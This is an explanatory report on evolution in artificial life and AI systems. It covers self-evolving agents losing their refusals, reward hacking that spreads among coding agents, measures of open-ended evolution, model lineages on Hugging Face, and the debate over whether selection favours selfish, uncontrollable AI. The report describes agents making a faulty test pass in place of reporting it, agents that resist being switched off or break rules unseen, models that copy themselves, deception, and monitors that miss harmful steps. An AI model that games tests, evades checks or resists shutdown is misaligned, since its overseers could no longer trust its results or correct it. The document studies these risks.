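Chance can still determine when a change begins. In one of Shao and colleagues' simulations, a customer-service agent behaved safely until about round 60 of 100, when it abruptly began behaving unsafely. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and its memory then linked refunds with success.

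*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison with agents that did not evolve. Over all the candidate tasks that its search for safety tests generated, evolved agents failed 32 per cent of the time and unevolved ones 24 per cent. This gap may overstate the difference, since the search steered towards tasks that would produce it. The paper also reports that evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests while their unevolved partners failed none, but this contrast is misleading by itself because the procedure searched for tests that only the evolved agent would fail.

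The remedies so far are partial. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusals from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. Zhao and colleagues found that storing refusals as well as successes limited the loss of safety, but the agents then refused more harmless tasks. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones, but it did worse when the harmful step was inside a tool the agent had made. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) proposes checking saved skills both when an agent writes them and when it reuses them.

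### Cheating that spreads between agents

A behaviour can itself be a replicator if agents adopt it from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. Under the rules, agents were not allowed to write code to suit particular tests and had to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

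Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Exposure explains only part of the difference from working alone, because a third of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. In a later experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, cheating rose from 44 per cent with none to 96 per cent with one.

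Cheats spread even after they were rejected. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to make the test pass.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Agents could see the latest code of six neighbours, unlabelled. Where honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, a factor of about 1.4 per round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating ended at 12 per cent.

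On a second problem in the same networks, however, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so little of the habit passed on. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That may not hold for related models or other settings. According to Vaid, another study found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

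That study, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), also found that cheating can lead a system to send more of its tasks to the agents that cheat. Selection then adds to the spread of cheating. The risk extends to evolving systems such as the Mendel Gödel Machine, whose agents learn from records of one another's work.

### What holds a trait in place

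Selection can also keep a trait steady. Ofria eventually stopped copying rates from rising in Avida by tracking how fast organisms actually copied themselves and removing any that outpaced their ancestors. This replaced a test in a separate environment, where organisms could behave differently.

Traits that reproduction depends on are also hard to lose. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents keep the ability to edit code 51 per cent of the time at each step. If nothing removed the failures, only about one lineage in 840 would keep the ability through ten steps. It lasts because agents without it leave no successors. Selection does not preserve the refusal of harmful requests in this way unless someone makes refusal a condition for being copied.

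A person can supply the missing judgement. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, relied on its user to discard the unproductive ones (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*). Relying on a person becomes difficult when a system produces changes faster than people can read them.

Repeating a test makes passing by luck less likely but doesn't prevent exploitation. A program with a 20 per cent chance of passing by luck has a 0.8 per cent chance of passing three independent runs, while one that has stored the answers passes every time. Held-out tests, which play no part in selection, can expose stored answers. In the example with ten kinds of input, the variant would score 7 on fresh inputs and the honest programs 8.

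Zhang and colleagues tested each of their best agents on the benchmark it had not evolved on. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, close to the 30.7 per cent of the agent evolved on Polyglot, so nearly all of the latter's gain was available without selection on Polyglot tasks. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, little better than the starting agent.

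Both benchmarks measure programming, so neither would show a drop in refusals. Also, once an experimenter uses the results of a held-out test to choose parents, the test becomes part of the score and is no longer independent.

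## Does evolution in these systems go on producing new things?

A fixed set of tests limits what selection can reward, so a population can stop improving once its programs pass every test. Life on Earth has kept producing new forms for billions of years, and researchers have made similar claims for the models of Ray, Holland and Lindgren. Evolution that keeps producing new adaptive forms without settling is usually called open-ended evolution. Researchers disagree about what counts as new and about how to tell that a system won't settle later.

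### What counts as new?

*The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar et al., 2019), a set of measures, lists the commonly accepted signs of open-ended evolution: continued novelty, growing diversity, growing complexity, and the appearance of new kinds of individual, as when single cells joined to form multicellular organisms. Novelty is the minimum, since neither diversity nor complexity can grow forever if nothing new appears. *Editorial Introduction* (Channon et al., 2024) also counts the ongoing evolution of evolvability as a type of open-endedness.

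In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a definition of open-endedness that depends on an observer who tries to predict a system's later output from what it has produced so far. The output has to stay novel, meaning that however much the observer has learned, output far enough in the future is harder to predict. It also has to be learnable, meaning that seeing more of it improves the predictions. A clock doesn't stay novel, because an observer soon predicts it perfectly, and a source of random numbers isn't learnable, because earlier numbers don't help in predicting later ones.

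A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A copying routine that shuffled every program would keep producing new genotypes, but not adaptive ones. The observer's definition does not require copying or selection, so a system in which nothing evolves could meet it. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.002, across 262,144 cellular automaton rules, between whether a rule supports self-replication and how novel its patterns are, as measured with an image-recognition model. A rule can therefore keep producing patterns that look new without supporting self-replication.

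### Counting what lasts

In the early 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed measuring adaptive novelty by how long innovations last, because a useful innovation tends to persist. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) turned this measure into a test for open-ended evolution.

The experimenter chooses a component to track, such as the genotype. A genotype's activity is the number of time steps in which it has existed so far. Diversity is the number of genotypes present, and mean activity is their total activity divided by diversity.

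Some genotypes last through luck, so the experimenter also runs a neutral shadow, a copy of the system without selection. The shadow has the same mutation rate, and each birth or death in the real run is matched by one in the shadow. But the individual that reproduces or dies in the shadow is chosen at random, so being well adapted doesn't help a genotype last there. Only activity above the shadow's level counts as adaptive.

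The last statistic, new activity, measures whether adaptive genotypes are still arriving. The experimenter finds the activity level that is equally likely in the real run and the shadow, adds up the activity counts that fall in a narrow band around it, and divides the sum by diversity. Genotypes in this band have lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful, but are not among the oldest.

Suppose four genotypes have existed for 900, 600, 80 and 20 steps. The total is 1,600 and the mean is 400. If the shadow's mean is 100, the adaptive part is 400 - 100 = 300. If the band runs from 500 to 700 steps, only the second genotype falls inside it, and new activity is 600 / 4 = 150.

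Bedau and colleagues used these statistics to sort long-term evolution into three classes.

| Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | bounded | zero | zero | all shadows; Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| Bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at moderate mutation rates, with frequent interaction and high resource taxes |
| Unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

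Echo, Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate, never reached the unbounded class. With almost no mutation, a single genotype lasted indefinitely in both the real run and the shadow, so the difference between them was zero. When mutation altered almost every child, no genotype lasted long enough for selection to matter.

*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) had earlier found no long-term trend in two simpler models. In Evita, a relative of Tierra without parasites, programs could gain only by copying themselves faster. Most of the improvement came at the very start, and the population then drifted among equally good genotypes. In Bugs, agents looked for food on blocks of nine squares. The best strategies cycled through more of a block's squares, up to the limit of nine, and the main innovations came in the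 first fifth of the run. In the fossil record, by contrast, total activity and diversity rose faster than linearly.

The fossil comparison is weaker than it looks. The data covered families of organisms instead of genotypes. Nobody can run a shadow of the biosphere, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family that left fossils was well adapted. They also acknowledged that recent fossils are easier to find than old ones, which can make diversity appear to rise.

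The test is also difficult to pass in a small world, because each genotype needs at least one individual to carry it, so diversity can't exceed the population size. Echo's agents lived on a fixed supply of resources, which made unbounded diversity impossible whatever they evolved. A system in a world of fixed size can pass only if its mean activity grows without limit, a possibility that Bedau and colleagues mentioned but had never observed.

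### Channon's claim for Geb

Alastair Channon reported such a case in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006). The system, Geb, is a grid of 400 squares that each hold at most one agent. A neural network controls each agent and takes input from the networks of nearby agents. The agent's genotype contains rules for growing the network. Agents can turn, move forward, kill the agent in front of them or reproduce with it. There is no food and no score, so all selection comes from what agents do to one another.

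In every run, the first species to dominate used a simple strategy. Its members turned in circles while trying to kill and mate, and they kept one another active through their signals. Other agents then evolved to respond to those signals by turning towards the circling agents and attacking them.

Channon counted the growth rules that agents used, leaving out the part of each rule in which many mutations have no effect. A typical run lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. Diversity was necessarily bounded, but new activity stayed positive, and mean activity kept rising and was far higher than the shadow's. By these statistics, Geb was the first artificial system without continuing human input to show unbounded evolution. Seventeen of the 20 runs behaved this way. Two of the others nearly died out, and in the third the only surviving species stopped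 reproducing.

Channon then criticised the test because a shadow that runs for millions of steps drifts away from the population it is supposed to match, so it no longer shows what chance would do to that population. Channon also noted that when diversity is bounded, a single component that never disappears makes mean activity rise for ever.

Channon therefore reset the shadow to match the real population every thousand steps. A component gained a point if it survived to the next check only in the real run, and lost a point if it survived only in the shadow. Channon also measured median activity, which one very old component can't inflate. It still rose throughout typical runs of more than eight million steps, though five of the 20 runs died out or stagnated.

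Dolson and colleagues object that even the median can mislead. A component that every agent needs gains activity just because selection preserves it. If slightly more than half the components are like this, the median will rise forever even if the rest of the population evolves only within limits. Positive new activity shows that useful components kept appearing in Geb, but it does not measure how much they added to what agents could do.

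Nobody could settle that by watching the agents either. Channon found the later networks practically impossible to understand and could not identify new behaviours as they emerged. Geb might therefore fail the test of learnability for a human observer. Each network also had at most 20 nodes, so complexity measured by node count could not keep growing.

### Measuring the signs separately

MODES replaces the single verdict with four measures. Instead of running a shadow, Dolson and colleagues mark every organism at one moment and, after a set number of generations, keep only those that still have living descendants. They then reduce each remaining genome to its working parts by replacing one instruction at a time with an instruction that does nothing. If fitness falls, the original instruction counts as informative. The measures are:

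- Change: how many of these reduced genomes were absent at the previous check.
- Novelty: how many have never appeared at any check.
- Complexity: the largest number of informative instructions in any one genome.
- Ecology: how many different genomes coexist and how evenly, measured by entropy.

The ecology score is 1 bit when two genomes each make up half of the surviving set, and 2 bits when four genomes each make up a quarter.

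Dolson and colleagues tested Avida without tasks and with rewards for the nine logic tasks. Novelty declined slowly in both cases. Without tasks, complexity rose quickly, fell and then levelled off as programs became more compact. With tasks, it was still rising at the end of the runs. Ecology, a measure of diversity, stayed low throughout. Avida with tasks could therefore meet a criterion of growing complexity over that period but not one of growing diversity.

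The filter does not remove drift completely. In a separate model with genomes of 20 bits, only a high mutation rate reliably sustained novelty, because drift let new lineages last long enough to pass the filter. If two instructions can each do the same job, the complexity measure counts neither, because removing either one does no harm. A fragile program can therefore appear more complex than a robust one. MODES also does not measure the appearance of new kinds of individual, though Dolson and colleagues hoped someone would add such a measure.

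### Why Tierra and Avida level off

Tierra favoured short programs until Ray gave longer ones more processor time. Guttenberg and Goldenfeld (2007) report in *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* that program length then grew in bursts, with longer and longer pauses between them. They cite an explanation by Russell Standish, who thought Tierra's environment was not rich enough to give longer programs much to do except copy themselves.

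Avida's environment offers more, but only what the experimenter has put in it. It rewards nine tasks, and a program that performs all of them gains nothing from performing others. Guttenberg and Goldenfeld report that complexity in a single niche rises to the maximum the niche can support and then stops. Zaman and colleagues added parasites, which made harder tasks advantageous to hosts, but the tasks still came from a fixed list. Dolson and colleagues, however, cite evidence that fitness keeps increasing in Avida indefinitely, presumably because programs can go on refining what they already do.

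Avida also limits what can evolve by treating each program as one individual. Several programs might evolve to depend on one another, but the standard rules give them no way to merge into a larger organism that reproduces as a unit. Counting genotypes would also fail to detect such a change unless it affected the genotypes.

Tim Taylor's Cosmos, a relative of Tierra described in *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life* (Taylor 1999), relaxed several of these rules. It has several thousand self-replicating programs, which collect energy from their surroundings and can send one another messages. An organism can consist of several cells running in parallel. Taylor varied the mutation rate, the energy supply and whether programs could read their neighbours' code, and repeated runs to see how much the outcome depended on chance.

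The experience led Taylor to criticise the whole approach. Models like Tierra and Cosmos still had a predefined organism structure and too few kinds of ecological interaction, and their programs did not compete for matter or energy as living organisms do. Taylor recommended paying more attention to what organisms can do in their environment and, before building another model, working out which environments and interactions open-ended evolution requires.

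### An arms race without a fixed top

Guttenberg and Goldenfeld argued that complexity can keep growing only if more complex organisms have an advantage over their competitors at every level of complexity, and if variation does not keep organisms at one particular level. A fixed list of tasks does not meet the first condition.

Guttenberg and Goldenfeld's model, Foodchain, has no tasks. Organisms on a grid try to eat their neighbours, and each has a genome of 2,048 letters drawn from an alphabet of 52. Four of the 52 are for attack, four are for defence, and the other 44 do nothing. An attacker wins if it has an unbroken string of attack letters that no defence string in the prey matches, so a longer attack string can always defeat a given defence. Guttenberg and Goldenfeld measured an organism's complexity as the length of its longest working string.

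Ordinary mutation tends to shorten long strings. A mutation inside a string has a 12 in 13 chance of shortening it, while one just beyond either end has a 1 in 13 chance of lengthening it. Shortening is therefore 60 times as likely as lengthening for a string of 10 letters, and 120 times as likely for one of 20. The benefit of an extra letter does not grow with length in this way, so at some length mutation cancels out selection for longer strings.

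Gene duplication, which copies a stretch of the genome to another place, has much less of this bias. Complexity grew only with the logarithm of time when duplication was absent. Duplication made it grow faster, but it still levelled off at a limit that depended on the mutation rate and the size of the grid. Lowering the mutation rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent per letter raised the limit on large grids but not on small ones.

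Guttenberg and Goldenfeld suggest that drift limits string length on small grids. A mutation that shortens a string without immediate harm has a probability of about 1/N of taking over a population of N by chance. Longer strings have more such mutations, so if useful lengthening mutations take over at a constant rate, gains and losses balance at a length proportional to N. Removing the fixed list of tasks exposed limits set by copying errors and population size.

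It is also debatable how much of this growth was new. Someone who had watched strings grow from eight letters to twelve could guess what would come next. Foodchain rewards greater complexity, but only of a kind its designers defined in advance.

### New genotypes without adaptation

*Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (Jain, Reimers and Nichele, October 2026) shows how weakly novelty and adaptation can be linked. In the simulation, every living cell on a grid has its own small neural network, which determines the cell's next state from the neighbouring cells. From time to time a cell receives a copy of a living neighbour's network, with random changes to some of its 40 connection weights. Jain and colleagues call this self-replication, but an outside routine makes the copies, so the networks are not self-replicating programs in the sense used here.

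The main experiment tested 24 settings on a grid of 200 by 200 cells, with five runs of 1,000 generations each. The population survived every run in 20 of the settings. The other four settings combined very short lives with frequent replacement of networks, and their populations died out within a few tens of generations.

The mutation rate had opposite effects on the number of genotypes and the number of visible cell types. In smaller runs with a low rate, many cell types coexisted but there were few different networks. With a high rate, there were many different networks but one cell type took over. Jain and colleagues suggest that mutations pile up until the networks give extreme outputs whatever their input, so cells with different networks look alike.

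Selection was only for survival, and Jain and colleagues describe the results as drift rather than adaptation. They do not claim to meet any formal criterion for open-endedness. They also did not record which cell each network came from, so they could not check their inferred family trees against the real ones.

### Has any run been long enough?

No finite run can prove that a system will never settle, and a system that seems settled may change again later. In Ray's runs that gave longer programs extra processor time, program length seemed to have levelled off by 100 million executed instructions, but much longer programs later took over. One of Langdon's small populations also improved very late in its run.

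Early growth can be just as misleading. Bedau and colleagues noted in 1997 that the rise in total activity in the fossil record resembles the first part of a Bugs run, before the agents had used up their opportunities, so the biosphere might also be in an early phase. They thought it more likely that activity keeps rising because organisms create niches for other organisms, which the artificial models did not allow.

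The verdict can also depend on the definition of "unbounded". In their 1998 test, Bedau and colleagues required growth roughly in proportion to time, or faster, so complexity that grew forever with the logarithm of time would count as bounded. Dolson and colleagues instead recommend fitting several curves to the data and checking whether the best one has an upper limit. Logarithmic growth has no upper limit, so it would count as unbounded. The same method gave an unbounded curve for fitness in Lenski's long-running experiment with bacteria.

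Recent experiments with language models are too short to provide much evidence. The self-editing agents with archives ran for at most a few hundred cycles, on benchmarks with a maximum score of 100 per cent. In Digital Red Queen, the champions' behaviour changed less and less from round to round. The best candidate for evidence of continuing adaptation comes from Channon's runs of Geb, but it relies on one measure in a world of at most 400 agents.

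Since every computer has finite memory, a practical test would be to run the same system in worlds of several sizes until each levels off. If larger worlds reach higher levels, size is at least part of what limits them. If all the worlds level off at the same point, the rules are probably responsible. Guttenberg and Goldenfeld did this with four grid sizes and found both kinds of limit. Larger grids allowed greater complexity, but at the higher mutation rate each doubling of the grid's width eventually added less than the one before. Bedau and colleagues expected larger worlds to make no difference to Evita or Bugs, but left that for others to test.

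## Are AI systems already subject to natural selection?

By Lewontin's conditions, AI systems are already subject to natural selection. Models differ from one another, later models inherit features from earlier ones, and developers build on some models far more often than on others. But dog breeding meets the same conditions, so we cannot use them to predict which traits will spread. That depends on what passes from one version to the next and who decides which versions to copy.

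| What passes to later versions | Who copies it | Where differences come from | What decides which versions spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights of an open model | Other developers | Further training, compression, merging with other models | Developers' choices |
| The data, designs and training methods behind a company's models | The company and its rivals | Research | Test results, costs and sales |
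| An agent's prompts, notes and tools | People, or programs they wrote | Edits by people or language models | Success at tasks |

A company that trains a new model from scratch does not copy the old model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If it reuses the old model's data, design and training method, those reused parts are the replicators.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

The best measurements come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many models' pages there name the earlier model they were made from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these records to draw family trees from a set of 1.86 million models. Some of the derived models are fine-tunes, which have been trained further, and others are quantizations, which store the weights less precisely to save memory.

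One tree starts with a model from IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's model had 18 children, five of them fine-tunes and 13 quantizations. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. Some lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep, but according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7 per cent of downloads went to models that developers had modified in two or more rounds.

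Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing the models' metadata, the short records that list details such as a model's licence, languages and task. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, as inheritance requires. But siblings were more alike than parent and child, a pattern that random mutation would not produce.

Suppose each record has 100 entries and each child differs from its parent in ten of them. If the changes are random, a child shares 90 entries with its parent, and two siblings share only about 81 with each other. If every child changes the same ten entries in the same way, siblings share all 100 with each other but still only 90 with their parent. The Hugging Face families are more like the second case.

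Parent and child models had different licences in 15 per cent of pairs. About 84 per cent of these changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive licences to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. The listed task changed in 23 per cent of pairs. Children also tended to list fewer languages, usually keeping English, and their documentation was about half as long as their parents'. Laufer and colleagues call these trends "drifts", using the word in a different sense from this report.

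Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures and developers' habits cause the trends. They may be right, but a difference between parent and child belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Selection for permissive licences would mean that models with such licences have more children, which these figures do not measure. Metadata is also a poor substitute for a genotype, because a developer can change the licence on a page without changing the model.

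### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition between companies and between countries will favour selfish AI. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an AI's own information spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. His premises are that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfishness.

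Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law and another telling its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks also compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one so embedded in a company's work that switching it off would be costly. The second is more likely to survive. AIs that merely seem useful may spread too, because people who rate AI answers reward the ones they believe are true.

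Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety. He cites the move from programs with explicit rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to deep learning systems that perform better but are much harder to understand. He expects less careful developers to outcompete any who build unselfish AIs.

The lawbreaking example depends on how likely and how large the penalties are. If an agent gains $10,000 each time it breaks a rule and one offence in 20 leads to a penalty, breaking the rule pays on average only when the penalty is below $200,000. Above that, selection by profit favours agents that obey the rule. The history of deep learning shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but opaque systems are not necessarily selfish.

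### The comparison with domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They object that Hendrycks uses this broad definition to show that AIs evolve, but then expects them to have the traits that blind selection produces in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich base their objection on Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", in which populations can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how faithfully individuals copy their features and how much their success depends on those features instead of luck. They argue that AI is a marginal case, mainly because developers borrow ideas from rival systems, which tangles the lineages, and because intelligent designers choose both the changes and the winners.

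Borrowing is a weaker reason than foresight, because selection can still act on whatever is borrowed, such as a training method, much as it acts on blocks of code in genetic programming. Boudry and Friederich expect foresight to matter even more if AIs come to design their own successors. But foresight does not end selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that direct the design of their descendants. In this model, later traits still depend on how successfully earlier AIs designed and spread descendants.

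Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. Owners often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, so selection favours obedience. In the same way, developers, customers and regulators can favour docile AIs. Airlines have become safer while competing with each other, partly because passengers avoid dangerous ones and regulators set standards.

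A "domesticated" AI could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AIs to kill. Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque.

Developers select for docility only if they measure it and let it affect which versions they copy. Shao and colleagues studied agents that improved at tasks while nobody scored their refusals, and these agents became much less likely to refuse requests to write malicious software. A trait can also deteriorate because it is linked to another trait that selection favours.

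### When a market selects the wrong trait

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, produced this effect with 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

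In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a small piece of text) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the language model rewrote the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents to make a replacement. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model had access to the payment rules. In a third version, without payments, the system replaced two randomly chosen agents each round.

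| Version (average of ten runs) | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Original agents with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

In the token market, accuracy collapsed although nothing penalised accuracy itself. Agents that wrote out less of their working saved money but made more mistakes, and the correlation between token use and accuracy across all agents was 0.82. Late in the runs, some agents had instructions such as "Silence is mandatory".

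Accuracy also rose in the version without selection. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the rewriting model tended to add helpful advice. About half of the improvement in the accuracy market could have come from this bias. In the token market, selection lowered accuracy.

This was a form of breeding, since the experimenters wrote the payment rules and an outside routine made the copies. The result therefore counts against the idea that human control of reproduction is enough to preserve the traits people want. A customer would soon notice a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten, but Pilgrim and colleagues point out that nobody checks the answers in some kinds of work.

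### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn about AI that can evolve. They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. One of their examples of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, where parasites evolved without anyone scoring the programs.

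Some see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, because people chose the benchmarks that largely determined which agents reproduced. Boudry has the better case, since the agents could not change the tests or the rule for choosing parents.

Müller and colleagues have three main arguments against relying on domestication. The first is that breeders selected animals for traits like fur colour or milk, which did not affect human control, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence, which might. Boudry answers that chess computers have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But programming skill, unlike chess skill, could help an AI evade a safety check. The contrast with animals is also overstated, since people have bred dogs for obedience, which directly affects control.

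The second argument concerns open models, which anyone can copy and modify. Müller and colleagues think so many users making their own choices resemble an ecosystem more than a farm. Boudry sees them as many breeders whose varied preferences make it less likely that all AIs will evolve in one direction. The Hugging Face records give some reason to doubt that conclusion, because many separate developers changed licences, languages and documentation in the same directions, though those trends do not involve selfishness.

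The third argument is that when control of AI reproduction is imperfect, selection favors systems that escape it, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. In a statement, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, therefore calls for human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

A calculation supports the argument but does not show that defences must be perfect. Suppose each system makes five copies of itself and then stops, and defenders delete 90 per cent of the copies. Each system leaves an average of 0.5 surviving copies, so the population halves every generation. A variant whose copies are deleted only half as often, at 45 per cent, leaves an average of 2.75, so it can spread quickly.

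Whether a variant that resists control appears depends on how many copies the population makes before it dies out. A population that starts with 1,000 systems makes about 10,000 copies. If one copy in a million is resistant, the chance of even one appearing is only 1 per cent. A population that starts with a million systems makes about 10 million copies, of which about ten would be resistant. Imperfect control can therefore work if it starts early, but a late response is likely to meet resistance.

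### Copying is not yet evolution

In tests, language models have copied themselves to other machines, sometimes without explicit instructions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability but think it could allow an ecosystem to form.

Programs that only make exact copies of themselves do not evolve, because the copies have no inherited differences for selection to act on. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread this way.

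Boudry agrees that AIs which reproduced and evolved without human control would be dangerous and very hard to eradicate, and supports a ban on releasing them. But Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, partly because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Boudry mentions humans as an exception, since they drove several large animal species to extinction, but thinks uncontrolled AIs would be different because they would face competition from controlled ones. This argument depends on the controlled AIs being reliable and capable enough to win.

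### Can tests catch rare failures?

In July 2026, *PNAS*, which had published the April paper, printed a shorter version of Boudry's arguments together with the reply. One of the reply's main points is that developers can judge complex AIs only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

A simple calculation supports Müller and colleagues on this point. If a model fails badly once in 100,000 tasks, there is a 90 per cent chance that 10,000 tests will not reveal the problem. A developer would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If people then gave the model a million tasks a day, it would fail about ten times a day. Selection cannot remove a fault that never shows up in testing. These figures also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, whereas Avida's organisms behaved differently when they were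 being tested.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing animals by their visible traits without knowing any genetics. That is true, but it does not make the problem less serious for AI, because a hidden fault in a model is shared by every exact copy rather than confined to one animal, as it would be in a dog. Breeding has also produced dangerous surprises, such as the poisonous potato varieties that Boudry and Friederich mention.

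The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm, citing countries that suspended a Covid vaccine over blood clots even though the disease caused far more clots. Evidence about evolution cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how to act under uncertainty.

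### Does deception need a lineage?

Genes for misleading wing patterns spread among moths because the patterns fool predators, even though no moth intends to deceive. Boudry argues that language models, by contrast, produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing, and that once a model is in use, its future copying does not depend on whether it fools anyone. In this view, deception would evolve only if deceptive AIs outcompeted honest ones over many generations.

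Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives an AI influence over people whether the deception comes from evolution or training. An AI could use that influence to gain new abilities, including the ability to reproduce with inherited variation.

The two positions are partly compatible. Explaining deception as an adaptation requires a history of selection, as with the Avida organisms that copied themselves slowly only when under test. But a single misleading answer can cause harm without any such history.

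Boudry's argument is weaker for models still in development. Developers compare versions and build on the ones that score well. If a version scores better because it tells its raters what they want to hear, misleading answers do affect which version developers copy. Boudry says companies retrain models when they find deception, but selection could still favour the kinds they miss. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to know which versions gave rise to which, and whether the more deceptive ones had more successors.

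### Proposed limits

Records of this kind are part of a proposal by Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They think that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in regulation unless someone can measure when a system has moved from one towards the other. They would assess five properties:

- whether the system can start new copies of itself
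- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting or merging
- whether rewards, sales, survival or other pressures favour some versions
- whether it can reach outside resources, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots

Developers of high-impact agents would also have to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and models. Before release, they would have to show that an agent cannot acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke. Agents would run in restricted environments, with independent logs of risky actions, and would have to pass shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions.

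The Darwin Gödel Machine already has inheritance, variation and selection, so these properties alone would not distinguish a contained experiment from a dangerous release. The ability to make copies and obtain machines without permission matters more. Most of Rana and Singh's "thresholds" are prohibitions or requirements without a measured level. Regulators could try to estimate, in contained tests, the average number of surviving copies that each copy produces without human approval. The population shrinks if this number is below one and can grow until something stops it if the number is above one.

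### Joint lineages of humans and AI

Humans and AI might combine instead of competing. Separate organisms have sometimes begun to reproduce as a single unit, as when ancient microbes merged to form complex cells. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that humans and AI devices could go through a similar change.

This would require interactions between people and their devices that affect fitness and keep changing as each responds to the other. Children would also have to inherit those interactions. Rainey suggests this could happen through a simple custom in which parents copy the contents of their AI devices to their children's devices. The devices would not need to reproduce by themselves, because the custom would tie their copying to human reproduction. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) proposes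 that selection could then act on the human and the AI together.

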